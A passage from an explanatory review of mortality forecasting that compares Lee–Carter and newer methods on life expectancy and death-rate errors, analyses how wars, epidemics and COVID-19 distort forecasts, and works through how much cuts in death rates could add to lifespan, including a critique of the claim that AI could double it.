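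The five methods did not differ significantly in how accurately they forecast life expectancy (p = 0.21). For men, the Lee–Miller variant almost halved the error in death rates but had a larger error in life expectancy than the original Lee–Carter method. All five methods forecast male life expectancy too low, by 0.6 to 1.0 years on average, because they extended past trends and men's mortality then fell faster than those trends implied.

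### How errors cancel in life expectancy

The two scores can rank the same forecasts in opposite order. In the next example, an imaginary population has three age groups, and people who die before 60 die, on average, midway through their age group.

| | Outcome | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of dying before 30 | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Chance of dying between 30 and 60 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
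| Average years lived after 60 | 24 | 23.3 | 21.8 |
| Life expectancy at birth (e0) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Mean absolute error in log death rates | | 0.24 | 0.03 |

In Forecast A, mortality among the young is half its true level, and the death rate after 60 is 3 percent too high. Of 1,000 births, 891 people reach 60 instead of 882, but they then live 0.7 years less on average. The two errors cancel, so life expectancy at birth (e0) is correct. Forecast B is exactly right up to age 60, but its death rate after 60 is 10 percent too high. Although its average error in log death rates is about an eighth of A's, its e0 is almost two years too low.

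The original Lee–Carter model made errors much like those in forecast A. Booth and colleagues fitted it to data from as far back as 1900, when mortality fell fastest among the young. The model therefore projected death rates that were much too low at young ages, especially for women, and slightly too high at older ages. Booth and colleagues conclude that small differences in the accuracy of life expectancy forecasts are "largely a matter of luck".

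They recommend also examining errors in the death rates, because a forecast with the right e0 but the wrong age pattern will give the wrong numbers of children and old people. Errors in log death rates are not a sufficient score on their own either, because they give every age equal weight. Forecast B would have an excellent score on this measure but would cost a pension fund a lot of money.

### Twenty-four versions of Lee–Carter

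Researchers who compare a new method with Lee–Carter may be using any of several models, and the choice matters a great deal. Booth and colleagues tested 24 combinations of fitting period, method of refitting the time index k_t and starting death rates. The table gives the mean absolute error in life expectancy for nine of them. The "short" fitting period, selected by the Booth–Maindonald–Smith procedure, typically started around 1970.

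| Years of data | Fitted start, k_t not refitted | Fitted start, k_t refitted to total deaths | Observed start, k_t not refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long (from 1900 or 1921) | 1.81 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| From 1950 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Short | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The worst version had almost four times the error of the best. It combined a long fitting period with fitted starting rates and did not refit k_t after the first fit. Without refitting, k_t declines more slowly and implies too low a life expectancy in the jump-off year, so the forecast starts low and rises too slowly. Either refitting k_t or starting from observed rates removed more than half the error.

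The short fitting period was best for life expectancy in every combination. This may not hold for longer horizons, since the test covered only 15 years and a trend from 15 or 20 years of data is an unreliable basis for forecasting the next 50.

### Repeating the test from many jump-off years

Shang and colleagues extended the comparison to ten methods and 14 countries, using each year from 1974 to 2003 as a jump-off year. Most of their results are for forecasts one year ahead. Life expectancy changes little in a year, so these results mainly measure how well each method reproduces current mortality.

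The Lee–Miller method, which starts from observed death rates, had a mean absolute error in life expectancy of 0.24 years for each sex. The Lee–Carter version with fitted starting rates and no refitting was off by 1.26 years for men and 1.48 for women when forecasting one year ahead. For death rates, the weighted Hyndman–Ullah method, which gives recent years more influence, was at least as accurate as any other in 26 of the 28 populations, but its advantage over the unweighted method disappeared in forecasts ten years ahead.

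Shang and colleagues also tried a much simpler baseline, a random walk with drift fitted directly to life expectancy. It leaves out age and adds the average past gain each year. For men, it was more accurate than Lee–Miller, the best of the ten methods for male life expectancy. Ten years ahead, Lee–Miller forecasts were 1.1 years too low on average, while the random walk was 0.4 years too high when fitted to all available data and 0.4 years too low when fitted to data from 1950 onward. Lee–Miller forecasts rise more and more slowly because a steady percentage fall in death rates adds less and less to life expectancy. The actual gains for men did not slow in this way.

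Ten years ahead, the straight line's forecasts for women were 0.8 to 1.3 years too high, while the weighted Hyndman–Ullah method's were only 0.4 years too low. One year ahead, the Hyndman–Ullah method is more accurate if each country counts in proportion to its population, but the straight line is more accurate if all 14 count equally. The ranking changes because of Iceland, where the Hyndman–Ullah method missed by 1.4 years. Iceland's population is so small that its death rates fluctuate greatly.

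The prediction intervals did worse than the point forecasts. Intervals meant to contain 80 percent of men's death rates one year ahead contained, on average, only 22 percent with the Lee–Miller method and 56 percent with the basic Hyndman–Ullah method.

*The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates* covers longer horizons, up to 25 years. It compares a version of the Lee–Carter model that starts from observed death rates with a model that gives each age group its own trend and links the groups through their random shocks. The two models produced similar point forecasts, most of which underestimated life expectancy because both models overestimated death rates above age 65.

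In that test, Lee–Carter's intervals for life expectancy were too wide, which its single index tends to cause, but its intervals for death rates at the oldest ages were much too narrow. Shang and colleagues, however, found Lee–Miller's intervals for life expectancy too narrow. The fitting periods probably explain much of the difference. Lee–Miller uses data from 1950 onward, whereas the working paper used every available year. Its longer series include wars and the 1918 influenza epidemic, which make the estimated shocks larger.

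### Accuracy depends on changes in the trend

In *A Validation Workflow for Mortality Forecasting*, Duerst, Schöley and Bohk-Ewald (2023) examined when the Lee–Carter model works rather than how it compares with other models. They fitted it to 30 years of data, forecast 20 years ahead, and repeated this from every possible jump-off year in 24 countries. The jump-off years ran from about 1780, in Sweden, to 1997.

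They then compared each error with the change in trend, defined as the yearly gain in life expectancy during the forecast period minus the yearly gain during the fitting period. If gains rise from 0.2 to 0.3 years per year, for example, a forecast that continues the old trend will be two years too low after 20 years. The errors followed this pattern closely, with forecasts too low when gains sped up and too high when they slowed. For women, the largest errors ranged from about 70 percent too low to 40 percent too high. The level of life expectancy had much less effect on the errors.

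Most of the large errors came from jump-off years between the late nineteenth century and about 1960. Forecasts for women from 1980 to 1997 were mostly accurate, and forecasts for men were somewhat worse throughout. Duerst and colleagues also used UN estimates for whole world regions, and the direction of the error again depended largely on the change in trend. They recommend the model only for high-income countries with low and steadily changing mortality.

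The regional differences in their forecast errors may come mostly from the periods covered rather than the places. For women, the root mean square error was 0.9 years in Japan and 4.3 years in Southern Europe. This measure squares the errors before averaging them, so large ones count for more. Japan's data begin in 1947, so its first forecast starts in 1976, while Italy's data begin in 1872 and include two world wars.

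A forecaster cannot use this result to choose a model, because nobody knows the change in trend until the forecast period is over. Recommending the model for countries with steady mortality assumes that their mortality will stay steady. A forecaster in Britain or the United States could reasonably have made that assumption in 2005, but gains in life expectancy slowed shortly afterwards.

### Forecasts up to 50 years ahead

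Pension systems need much longer forecasts than most of these tests cover. Clark (2026), in *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space*, tested forecasts up to 50 years ahead with a new method built on data for 48 populations. A Tucker decomposition compresses a table with more than two dimensions, here sex, age, country and year. Clark uses it to reduce each country's mortality in a given year to five scores. One gives the overall level and accounts for 92 percent of the variation, and the other four describe the pattern by age and sex.

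The method assumes that countries follow a common path as mortality falls. It uses the other countries' histories to estimate how fast the level score usually changes at each level of mortality, giving the most weight to recent decades. It moves the country's level forward at that speed, one year at a time. The four pattern scores start at the country's own values and drift toward those typical of its new level, closing half the gap in 12 to 32 years. The method then rebuilds the death rates for both sexes and calculates life expectancy from them. Clark calls it a flow field because each position on the path determines the speed and direction of the next step.

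Clark compared it with Lee–Carter, Hyndman–Ullah and a reimplementation of the UN method on 9,507 test points, each a combination of country, jump-off year and horizon. The errors are in years of life expectancy.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Bias | Root mean square error | Mean absolute error, 1–5 years ahead | Mean absolute error, 26–50 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow field | 4.1 | +1.1 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
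| Lee–Carter | 3.8 | −3.2 | 5.6 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Hyndman–Ullah | 4.1 | −3.5 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 6.8 |
| UN method, reimplemented | 4.8 | +3.3 | 7.8 | 1.1 | 7.1 |

Lee–Carter had the lowest mean absolute error overall. The three established methods were more accurate than the flow field in the early years of the forecast, but less accurate beyond about 12 years. A single average would hide this change, and its value would depend on how many short and long forecasts the researcher included.

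The flow field's error in the first five years is strikingly large. Clark attributes it to missing information about the country's recent trend, which the best settings in the test gave no weight. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because life expectancy usually changes by only about a year in five years, so misjudging the speed of change would rarely produce an error of three years by itself. The method probably also introduces a jump-off error, because the five scores only approximate a country's death rates and the correction for what they miss halves every two years. Assuming no change might well have been more accurate over these years.

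Clark considers the low bias the most important result because systematic errors, unlike random ones, do not average out across populations. This argument is good for forecasting the world's population but much weaker for a national pension system, which gains nothing if an error of +5 years at home offsets one of −5 years abroad. The flow field's errors were also larger on average than Lee–Carter's, and its higher root mean square error suggests that more of them were very large.

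One likely cause of Lee–Carter's bias of −3.2 years is that gains in life expectancy sped up in the first half of the twentieth century, a period for which Duerst and colleagues also found Lee–Carter forecasts too low. Clark argues instead that the decline in mortality slowed and the extrapolated trend overshot it, but that would make the life expectancy forecasts too high.

The choice of baseline is another likely cause. Clark used the Lee–Carter version with fitted starting rates and no refitting of k_t. With a long fitting period, this version had the largest error in life expectancy in the 2006 comparison, 1.0 year larger than the original model's. The flow field's lead over Lee–Carter at 26 to 50 years is also 1.0 year. The horizons differ too much to subtract one figure from the other, but a stronger version of Lee–Carter could plausibly remove much of that lead, and it would almost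 certainly push the horizon at which the ranking changes beyond 12 years. The test gives some support to the idea that experience from other countries helps at long horizons, but it does not show that the flow field beats the best demographic models there.

### Passing every age through one number

The UN method projects life expectancy first and then finds death rates that match it. Clark objects that this reduces the whole pattern of mortality by age and sex to a single number and then tries to recover the pattern from that number. Many different sets of death rates give the same life expectancy, as forecast A showed, so life expectancy alone cannot identify the right set.

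Clark compared forecast death rates on about 1.66 million test points, giving more weight to ages that more people reach. The mean absolute error in log death rates was 0.42 for the flow field and 1.14 for the reimplemented UN method. In the first five years, the UN method forecast life expectancy much more accurately, but its errors in death rates were almost six times as large as the flow field's. This is the clearest example in these studies of a method doing better on one measure but much worse on another.

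The objection is sound in principle, but the size of the gap probably reflects this implementation more than the idea. An error of 1.14 means death rates were typically wrong by a factor of three. In the 2006 comparison, the original Lee–Carter model, which also uses one number per year, had an error of only 0.38. When Clark gave the reimplementation the correct life expectancy for six countries, the error in log death rates was 0.09. So a model can recover the age pattern quite well from one number if the rest of the model describes the country accurately.

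At long horizons, the flow field also comes to depend on one number, the level score, which increasingly determines the death rates at every age as the four pattern scores drift toward their typical values. The flow field's advantage over the reimplemented UN method was smallest at horizons of 26 to 50 years, with an error of 0.63 against 0.86.

Clark fitted the reimplementation only to the Human Mortality Database so that all four methods would use the same data. This made the comparison fairer, but the reimplementation lacked the information from about 200 countries and areas that the real UN method uses. It also lacked the adjustments that UN staff make for implausible results. The test is therefore direct evidence about the formula but only indirect evidence about the UN's published projections.

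### Conditions for a fair comparison

A new method should have to beat the strongest simple baselines. For death rates, these include Lee–Carter versions that start from observed rates or use a short fitting period. For life expectancy, they include a straight line fitted to e0, which Shang and colleagues found hard to beat for men, and, at horizons of a few years, an assumption of no change. If a new method beats only a Lee–Carter forecast whose starting life expectancy is a year too low, its advantage may come entirely from that starting error.

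The test must also be free of data leakage, which occurs when a model is trained on data from the period it is meant to forecast. Withholding the tested country's later years does not always prevent leakage. Mortality in Sweden and Norway moves closely together, so a forecast for Sweden that starts in 1950 has an unfair advantage if the model was trained on Norwegian data for 1970.

Clark removed each country from the data before forecasting it, which is a demanding test of whether the method works for an unfamiliar population. But Clark describes the model as using "all available years" of the other 47, while the algorithm in the appendix uses only the years up to the jump-off year. If the first description is right, the flow field was built with information about later mortality that the Lee–Carter forecasts lacked. Clark also chose the method's settings on all 48 populations, which probably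 matters less because there were only 15 combinations to choose from. A cleaner procedure would choose the settings on early jump-off years and score the method on later ones.

Clark's 95 percent prediction intervals contained 94.9 percent of outcomes, but only after an adjustment that used the errors from those same outcomes. The adjustment largely explains the close match, and only new data can show whether the intervals are reliable.

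Several jump-off years are necessary, but pooling their results can let a few countries dominate. Clark started forecasts after the first 20 years of each series and every ten years after that, each running up to 50 years ahead. Under that rule, a country with 60 yearly life tables provides 100 test points, and one with 200 provides 800. The average then depends heavily on countries such as Sweden and on jump-off years before modern medicine. Averaging within each country first would correct the imbalance between countries, and separate results for recent jump-off years would be more useful to anyone forecasting today.

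Researchers should report the bias and mean absolute error for both death rates and life expectancy, separately for each horizon. An insurer setting prices for the next five years and a government planning pensions for the next fifty could reasonably choose different methods from the same test. For the insurer, Clark's results favor any of the three established methods over the flow field. The government has much less evidence to use, because every 50-year forecast that anyone can score today started by the mid-1970s.

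## Wars, epidemics and other sudden changes in mortality

Duerst and colleagues found that changes in the trend cause most of the large errors in Lee–Carter forecasts. The most sudden changes come from wars, epidemics and political collapse. Demographers call an abrupt departure of death rates from their trend a mortality shock. A shock makes period life expectancy misleading for the year it happens. It can also make later forecasts less accurate, because the unusual death rates become part of the data.

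### How much a shock changes life expectancy

Life table entropy, H, measures how strongly life expectancy responds to mortality. If death rates at all ages rise by the same fraction δ, life expectancy at birth changes by about

−H × δ × e0

Multiplying every death rate by 1 + δ raises the share of people who survive to each age to the power 1 + δ. If 80 percent normally reach some age, a 10 percent rise in all earlier death rates leaves 0.8^1.1, or 78.2 percent. Adding up these losses over all ages gives the fall in life expectancy. For small changes, it follows the formula above with

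H = −(sum of s_x ln s_x) / (sum of s_x)

where s_x is the share of newborns who survive to age x.

Goldstein and Lee (2020), in *Demographic perspectives on the mortality of COVID-19 and other epidemics*, give a second form of H that is easier to interpret, the average remaining life expectancy at death divided by e0. Everyone in a life table dies once, so a 10 percent rise in death rates acts roughly like one extra death for every ten people, and each extra death removes H × e0 years on average.

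*Cross-sectional Average Length of Life Entropy (ℋCAL)* traces the entropy measure H to the demographers Leser and Keyfitz and describes two reference cases. H would be 0 if everyone died at the same age and 1 if the death rate were the same at all ages. In the second case, a 1 percent rise in mortality would reduce life expectancy by 1 percent.

H is about 0.15 when calculated from the survivors in the 2024 US life table of Arias and colleagues. With life expectancy at 79, the average death therefore takes away about 12 years of life, and a 10 percent rise in all death rates would lower life expectancy by 0.15 × 0.10 × 79, or 1.2 years. The loss is smaller where fewer people die young. Duerst and colleagues report that the average death among women in 2016 took away 11.4 years in the United States but only 8.7 in Spain, so the same 10 percent rise would lower life expectancy by 1.1 years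 for American women and 0.9 for Spanish women.

The formula is less accurate for large shocks. Goldstein and Lee considered a hypothetical epidemic that kills a million Americans in one year, which raises the number of deaths by a third. The formula gives a loss of 3.9 years of life expectancy, whereas their full calculation with the age pattern of COVID-19 deaths gives 2.9. They attribute the difference to the slightly older ages of people who die of COVID-19. But raising every death rate in the 2024 table by a third lowers life expectancy by about 3.5 years, so the approximation probably causes almost half of the difference.

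### Lost years and lost days

A one-year shock that lowers period life expectancy by 1.2 years shortens the lives of people now living by much less on average, because the period table applies that year's death rates to every year of life. About 0.9 percent of Americans die in a normal year, so a 10 percent rise in mortality adds deaths equal to about 0.1 percent of the population. If each person who dies early loses 12 years, the average loss across the population is 0.001 × 12 = 0.012 years, or about four days.

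This imaginary repetition accounts for most of the gap between 1.2 years and four days. Goldstein and Lee's formulas imply that, in a population whose size and age structure stay constant, one year of higher mortality shortens each living person's remaining life by H × δ years on average. Period life expectancy falls by H × δ × e0, which is e0, or about 79, times as much. The US population is younger than a constant population with the same death rates, which widens the gap further.

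In Goldstein and Lee's scenario, the million people who die lose an average of 11.7 years of life each. Spread over 330 million Americans, that is 13 days each, less than a thousandth of the 45.8 years they had left on average. Rousson and Locatelli (2022), in *On the impacts of the COVID-19 pandemic on mortality*, made the same calculation for 12 European countries, using the rise in deaths from all causes between 2019 and 2020. Period life expectancy for Spanish men fell by 1.3 years, but the loss per living man was only 5.0 days. The largest loss per person was 8.7 days, among Lithuanian men, and Finland, Luxembourg, Denmark and Norway had no significant loss. Losses differed greatly by age, and 90-year-olds in some countries lost about 40 days.

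The smaller number is the better guide to how long people now alive will live, if mortality returns to normal. The larger one is still useful for comparing the severity of mortality between years. A forecaster who uses the drop in period life expectancy as a new starting point assumes that the epidemic's effect on mortality will continue indefinitely.

### Brief spikes and lasting breaks

Some shocks affect mortality for a year or two, while others change its course for decades. The table shows life expectancy for both sexes combined in four episodes. The figures for Russia and South Africa are rounded.

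| Episode | Before | Lowest | Later | Years to pass the earlier level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, influenza | 50.9 (1917) | 39.1 (1918) | 54.7 (1919) | 1 to 2 |
| Russia after the Soviet collapse | 69 (1990) | 64 (1994) | 73 (2023) | About 20 |
| South Africa, HIV | 63 (early 1990s) | 54 (mid-2000s) | 66 (2019) | More than 20 |
| United States, COVID-19 | 78.8 (2019) | 76.4 (2021) | 79.0 (2024) | 5 |

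The influenza epidemic of 1918 is the clearest example of a spike in mortality. US life expectancy fell by 11.8 years, but in 1919 it was higher than before the epidemic. *A national-level analysis of life expectancy associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* gives the same figure for the fall. Goldstein and Lee estimate that influenza killed 675,000 people, or 6.4 per thousand, at an average age of about 30, and that victims lost an average of almost 39 years of life. This equals about 90 days per living American, seven times the loss in their scenario of a million COVID-19 deaths, because influenza killed a larger share of the population and much younger people.

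In *The 1918 Influenza Epidemic's Effects on Sex Differentials in Mortality*, Noymer and Garenne (2000) found that American women lost most of their mortality advantage over men after 1918 and did not regain it until the 1930s. They suggest that influenza killed many people who already had tuberculosis, which reduced tuberculosis deaths in the following years, especially among men. A forecaster who removes only 1918 from the data therefore still has a decade of unusual sex differences in mortality.

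Shocks can also coincide. Rousson and Locatelli estimate that Finnish men lost 246 days of life each to the 1918 influenza and Finnish women 42. Finland also fought a civil war that year, which probably explains most of the difference between men and women. Their estimate compares total mortality in 1917 and 1918, so it can't separate war deaths from influenza deaths.

During and after the breakup of the Soviet Union, male life expectancy in Russia fell from about 64 years in 1990 to less than 58 in 1994, mainly because more working-age men died of heart disease, alcohol poisoning, accidents and violence. Part of the fall was a return to earlier levels, since a campaign against alcohol had temporarily lowered mortality in the mid-1980s. Life expectancy for both sexes partly recovered by 1998, fell again, and did not pass its 1990 level until about 2011. A forecaster in 1995 could not have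 known for sure whether the high mortality of the previous three years was temporary or would last.

HIV in southern Africa was harder to recognize as a shock. South African life expectancy fell by only about 0.7 years annually for more than a decade, so no single year stood out. Deaths were concentrated among young adults and small children, which also changed the age pattern that the Lee–Carter model assumes is fixed. Antiretroviral treatment, which the public health system began to provide widely in 2004, reversed the decline. A forecast made by extending the trend observed between the early 1990s and 2005 would have put life expectancy at about 44 years in 2019, but it was actually about 66. The data already reflected the epidemic, and the forecast would have failed because of a medical advance.

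### The uneven recovery from COVID-19

Researchers have used demographic models to estimate what mortality would have been without the COVID-19 pandemic. *Effects of covid-19 pandemic on life expectancy and premature mortality in 2020* compared life expectancy in 37 countries and regions with the Lee–Carter model's projections for 2020. Men lost 2.3 years of life expectancy in both Russia and the United States, while life expectancy rose in New Zealand, Taiwan and Norway. Comparing 2020 with 2019 usually understates the loss, because it leaves out the improvement expected without the pandemic. *The effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on life expectancy in 27 countries* estimates that life expectancy would have risen in 21 of them.

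These estimates include the model's error. If a Lee–Carter model starts its forecast from fitted death rates, the jump-off error alone could be as large as the effect of the pandemic.

In *Life expectancy changes since COVID-19*, Schöley, Aburto and colleagues (2022) followed 29 countries through 2021 and found that Western Europe had begun to recover, while Eastern Europe and the United States still had large life expectancy deficits. US life expectancy fell by 2.4 years between 2019 and 2021 (2.8 years for men and 2.1 for women), according to *QuickStats* (2023). By 2024 it was slightly above its 2019 level for men and back at that level for women.

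The end of the pandemic explains only part of the later US recovery. Arias and colleagues break down the gain of 0.6 years between 2023 and 2024 by cause of death. Fewer fatal accidents, a category that includes most drug overdoses, made up 45 percent of the improvements, and fewer COVID-19 deaths made up 11 percent. The decline continued in 2025, when the US death rate fell to about 689 per 100,000 people, the lowest in more than a century of records, as Hayden (2026), in *U.S. Life Expectancy Reaches New Record High in 2025*, reports. Life expectancy therefore probably reached a record too. (The Social Security figure of 776 for 2024 is adjusted to a different age structure, so the two rates are not comparable.)

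Global life expectancy has roughly returned to its level before the COVID-19 pandemic. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025) estimates that it fell from 76.3 years in 2019 to 74.7 in 2021 for women, and from 71.4 to 69.3 for men. By 2023 it had returned to 76.3 and 71.5. Age-adjusted mortality was at or below its 2019 level in 126 of the 204 countries and territories, but still above it in the other 78. The World Health Organization's estimates are similar, at 73.4 years for both sexes combined in 2019 and 73.3 in 2023, according to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). But healthy life expectancy, the average number of years lived in good health, was still 0.4 years lower than in 2019.

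Life expectancy can return to its 2019 level and still be below its earlier trend. Global life expectancy rose by about a third of a year annually between 1950 and 2019, and at that pace it would have gained another 1.4 years by 2023. The pace had slowed in many countries before the pandemic, so the true shortfall is probably smaller. For the United States, the size of the shortfall depends on the trend chosen. Life expectancy in 2024 was almost exactly where the slow gains of 2015 to 2019 would have put it, but about 0.6 years below an extension of the faster gains in the decade to 2005.

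British mortality in the first three quarters of 2026 was lower than in the same months of any earlier year on record, for both men and women, according to the Continuous Mortality Investigation figures in Professional Pensions' *Mortality rates in 2026 continue to hit record lows, CMI finds* (2026). Mortality has fallen in all age groups over the past three years. This makes a lasting break in the British trend less likely, though the improvement could be temporary.

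### What a shock does to the forecast

The usual Lee–Carter forecast treats every shock as permanent, and the damage depends on where the shock falls in the data.

The next table assumes 50 yearly changes in the index k_t, with a true drift of −1.5 and ordinary random variation with a standard deviation of 2. An epidemic or other shock adds 10 points to k_t, which raises the death rate by 22 percent at an age where b_x = 0.02. Forecast errors are measured against a path in which mortality resumes its old rate of decline. This path starts from the old level after a one-year shock and from the higher level after a permanent one.

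| Shock | Error in starting k_t | Error in yearly drift | Error in death rate after 20 years | Estimated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year, at the start of the data | 0 | −0.2 | −8% | 2.4 |
| One year, in the middle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 |
| One year, in the jump-off year | +10 | +0.2 | +32% | 2.4 |
| Permanent, in the middle | 0 | +0.2 | +8% | 2.4 |

A mortality spike in the middle of the data does not affect the central forecast, because the rise and the later fall cancel in the average yearly change. But the two very large changes raise the estimated standard deviation from 2 to 2.8, which makes the prediction intervals about 40 percent wider. A spike in the jump-off year does far more harm, because it distorts both the starting point and the slope. If death rates at all ages were 32 percent too high, forecast life expectancy would be about three years too low.

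A lasting change in the pace of decline causes a different error. Suppose k_t falls by 1.5 a year for 40 years and then by 0.5 a year for the last ten. The estimated drift is −1.3 a year. If the slower pace continues, the forecast death rate at this age is 27 percent too low after 20 years, even though no single year was exceptional.

A forecast that held US life expectancy at its 2019 level would have been 0.2 years too low in 2024, while the same method with 2021 as the jump-off year would have been 2.6 years too low. A researcher who tests forecasts across the pandemic should therefore report results separately for jump-off years before, during and after it.

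Shocks were less visible when forecasters used longer intervals. Until 2022 the UN Population Division worked with five-year periods, so if life expectancy fell by five years for a single year, the estimates would have shown a fall of about one year for the whole period. Its estimates now use single years and include deaths from conflicts, natural disasters and epidemics. Single-year estimates describe the past more accurately, but they also make it more important to decide how to treat an exceptional final year of data.

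### Taking shocks out of the data

Lee and Carter's separate term for the 1918 epidemic is a dummy variable, which equals 1 in the exceptional year and 0 otherwise. If the forecaster omits this term from future years, the forecast interval excludes the risk of another epidemic. The method also requires the forecaster to know when the shock ended. In the example above, keeping a shock in the jump-off year that proves temporary makes the forecast death rate 32 percent too high after 20 years. Removing one that proves permanent makes it about 18 percent too low, even if the drift is correct.

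Robust methods, such as the robust version of Hyndman–Ullah, limit the effect of exceptional years automatically. A simpler method estimates the drift from the median yearly change instead of the average, so a few extreme changes have little influence. These methods suit an isolated war or epidemic, but they can discard the first evidence of a lasting change. A robust model fitted to Russian data in 1995 might have discarded the years most like the next decade, and a robust model would probably not have flagged the gradual rise in HIV deaths.

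Forecasters can also give the affected years less weight or drop them, as the UN staff and the US Social Security actuaries do with the pandemic. Dropping them is reasonable for a country that has clearly recovered, but harder to defend where mortality is still high, because it discards the evidence against a recovery. By contrast, methods that give recent years more weight rely most on the pandemic years when the jump-off year is 2022, unless the forecaster intervenes.

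Some forecasters add jumps to the random walk so that the prediction interval accounts for future disasters. Suppose that each year has a 2 percent chance of a 10-point jump in k_t. If each jump lasts one year, the jumps add about 2 to the variance of k_t in any future year. If jumps are permanent, they accumulate and add about 39 after 20 years, compared with 80 from the ordinary shocks. Permanent jumps also raise the average forecast for that year by 4 points, compared with 0.2 for temporary jumps.

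The forecaster therefore needs to know how often jumps happen, how large they are and how long they last. A single country's history contains too few jumps to estimate these well. If a jump had a 2 percent chance of happening each year, more than a third of 50-year series would contain none. Pooling countries helps less than it seems to, because a pandemic or world war strikes many of them together. Jump models are still useful for insurers pricing extreme losses, but their probabilities depend heavily on judgment.

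### Modeling exceptional years separately

In *Multi-dimensional Mortality*, Clark (2026) excludes country-years affected by wars, respiratory pandemics such as influenza and COVID-19, or pandemics of intestinal disease from the main model. This model, part of a system called MDMx, describes ordinary mortality by age and sex using a Tucker decomposition of the remaining Human Mortality Database data, like the one behind Clark's flow-field forecasts. Clark builds a second model from the excluded country-years.

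A neural network estimates what ordinary mortality would have been in each exceptional year. The difference between this estimate and the observed death rates gives a disruption profile, which describes how a type of event changes mortality at each age for men and women. A separate number measures the disruption's intensity. An analyst can add the profile of a war or pandemic to an ordinary life table, or test whether an unfamiliar life table contains a disruption.

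This separation keeps information that a dummy variable for the overall index would lose. The 1918 influenza killed many young adults, while COVID-19 mostly killed older people, so two epidemics with the same number of deaths can have very different effects on life expectancy. But because of COVID-19, the separation also left the main model with no ordinary observations for 2020. Without the extra baseline estimate, the model's reconstruction for Swedish men that year would be equivalent to a 50 percent chance of dying at every age. The results for exceptional years therefore depend on how well the neural network estimates the missing values.

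In a backtest with six jump-off years and forecasts up to 15 years ahead, MDMx had a mean absolute error of 1.44 years in life expectancy. It matched the Hyndman–Ullah method and was 17 percent more accurate than Lee–Carter. Its 95 percent intervals contained 93.7 percent of outcomes. These scores measure the whole system, so they give little indication of how much the treatment of exceptional years contributed. MDMx cannot forecast when the next war will start. An analyst can use it to calculate the effect of an assumed disaster, but must supply the date and severity.

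### Weather as an input

Some causes of short-term variation can be measured directly. Min, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Mortality Forecasting under Climate Risk*, added weather to the Lee–Carter model and to the Li–Lee model for related populations. They used weekly deaths in Athens, Lisbon and Rome from 2015 to 2019 and a daily index combining temperature, wind, humidity and radiation.

The demographic part of the model represents the long-term decline in mortality, seasonal changes and random variation. The weather part estimates how conditions over the previous 21 days affect deaths in each age group, with extra terms for heat waves and cold waves. Min and colleagues estimate the two parts in turn, removing the current estimate of one from the data before updating the other, until the estimates converge. They found mortality rises in very hot and very cold weather. In most comparisons,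 their models forecast mortality 1 to 18 months ahead more accurately than four alternatives.

This approach could help with the jump-off problem. If a severe winter caused part of last year's mortality, a forecaster could remove that part and start from more typical conditions. Forecasting future deaths from weather is harder, because nobody can predict a particular heat wave a year ahead. Testing the method with the actual weather from the forecast period would therefore overstate how accurate it would be in use.

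Min and colleagues use climate scenarios to project mortality to 2045, and find fewer winter deaths and more summer deaths. Total mortality is at first slightly lower with very high greenhouse-gas emissions than with low emissions, then becomes higher. Five years of data from three southern European cities are a narrow basis for these projections, especially if people adapt to heat with air conditioning or better warnings.

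### Sudden improvement

A medical breakthrough, such as treatment for HIV, would have the opposite effect on a forecast from an epidemic. Even large medical advances add fewer years of life than people might expect, because adult death rates rise by about 10 percent with each year of age. Multiplying all death rates by R is therefore like changing everyone's age by ln(R) / 0.10 years.

Goldstein and Lee use this relationship to describe an epidemic as temporary aging. If a million people die of COVID-19 in three months, on top of the 750,000 who would normally die, death rates are 2.33 times their usual level. For those months, an 80-year-old has the same risk of dying as someone aged 88.5 normally has.

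The same calculation applies to falls in mortality. If death rates rise by 10 percent with each year of age, halving them all gives everyone the risk of someone ln(2) / 0.10 = 6.9 years younger, which adds about seven years to life expectancy. In Goldstein and Lee's US data, death rates rise by 8.6 percent per year of age, so halving them would add about eight years.

| Cut in death rates at every age | Approximate gain in life expectancy (years) |
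|---|---|
| 50% | 7 |
| 90% | 23 |
| 99% | 46 |
| 99.9% | 69 |
| 99.97% | 80 |

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in the October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could speed up biology enough to double the human lifespan, to about 150 years. Raising life expectancy from 80 to 160 by lowering death rates at all ages would require dividing them by e^8, or roughly 3,000, and even reaching 150 would require dividing them by about 1,100. After a 3,000-fold cut, Americans in their early eighties would have about a sixth of the yearly risk of death that children aged 5 to 9 have now. Curing the diseases that cause nine-tenths of deaths at every age would add only about 23 years.

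Amodei points out that life expectancy almost doubled during the twentieth century. That is a weak precedent for another doubling, because much of the gain came from falling child mortality, which has little further to fall in rich countries. Amodei acknowledges that a second doubling would instead require treatments that slow aging.

If aging slowed, death rates would rise by less than 10 percent with each year of age, and life expectancy could arithmetically double without a 3,000-fold cut in death rates at every age. Suppose that the death rate is 0.0004 at age 30 and that almost nobody dies earlier. Life expectancy is then about 80 if the death rate rises by 10 percent a year, about 117 if it rises by 5 percent, and about 160 if it rises by 3 percent. Even halving the pace of aging would therefore not double life expectancy, and no treatment has been shown to slow human aging by anything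 close to that much.

A treatment of this kind would also take a long time to have its full effect on period life expectancy. If it halves the pace of aging, someone who first receives it at 70 will have the same risk of death at 80 as today's 75-year-olds. Once everyone over 30 receives the treatment, period life expectancy rises by about half a year annually, twice the pace of the best-practice trend. At that pace, a gain of 35 years would take 70 years. A much faster rise would require a treatment that reversed past aging or sharply lowered death rates in some other way.

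## Machine learning added to demographic models

Even in years without mortality shocks, the Lee–Carter model makes systematic errors, such as forecasting too few deaths at the same ages every year. Many researchers therefore keep the demographic model and use machine learning to improve one part of it. The algorithm then has much less to learn, because the demographic model already describes how mortality varies by age and declines over time.

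### Correcting what the model misses

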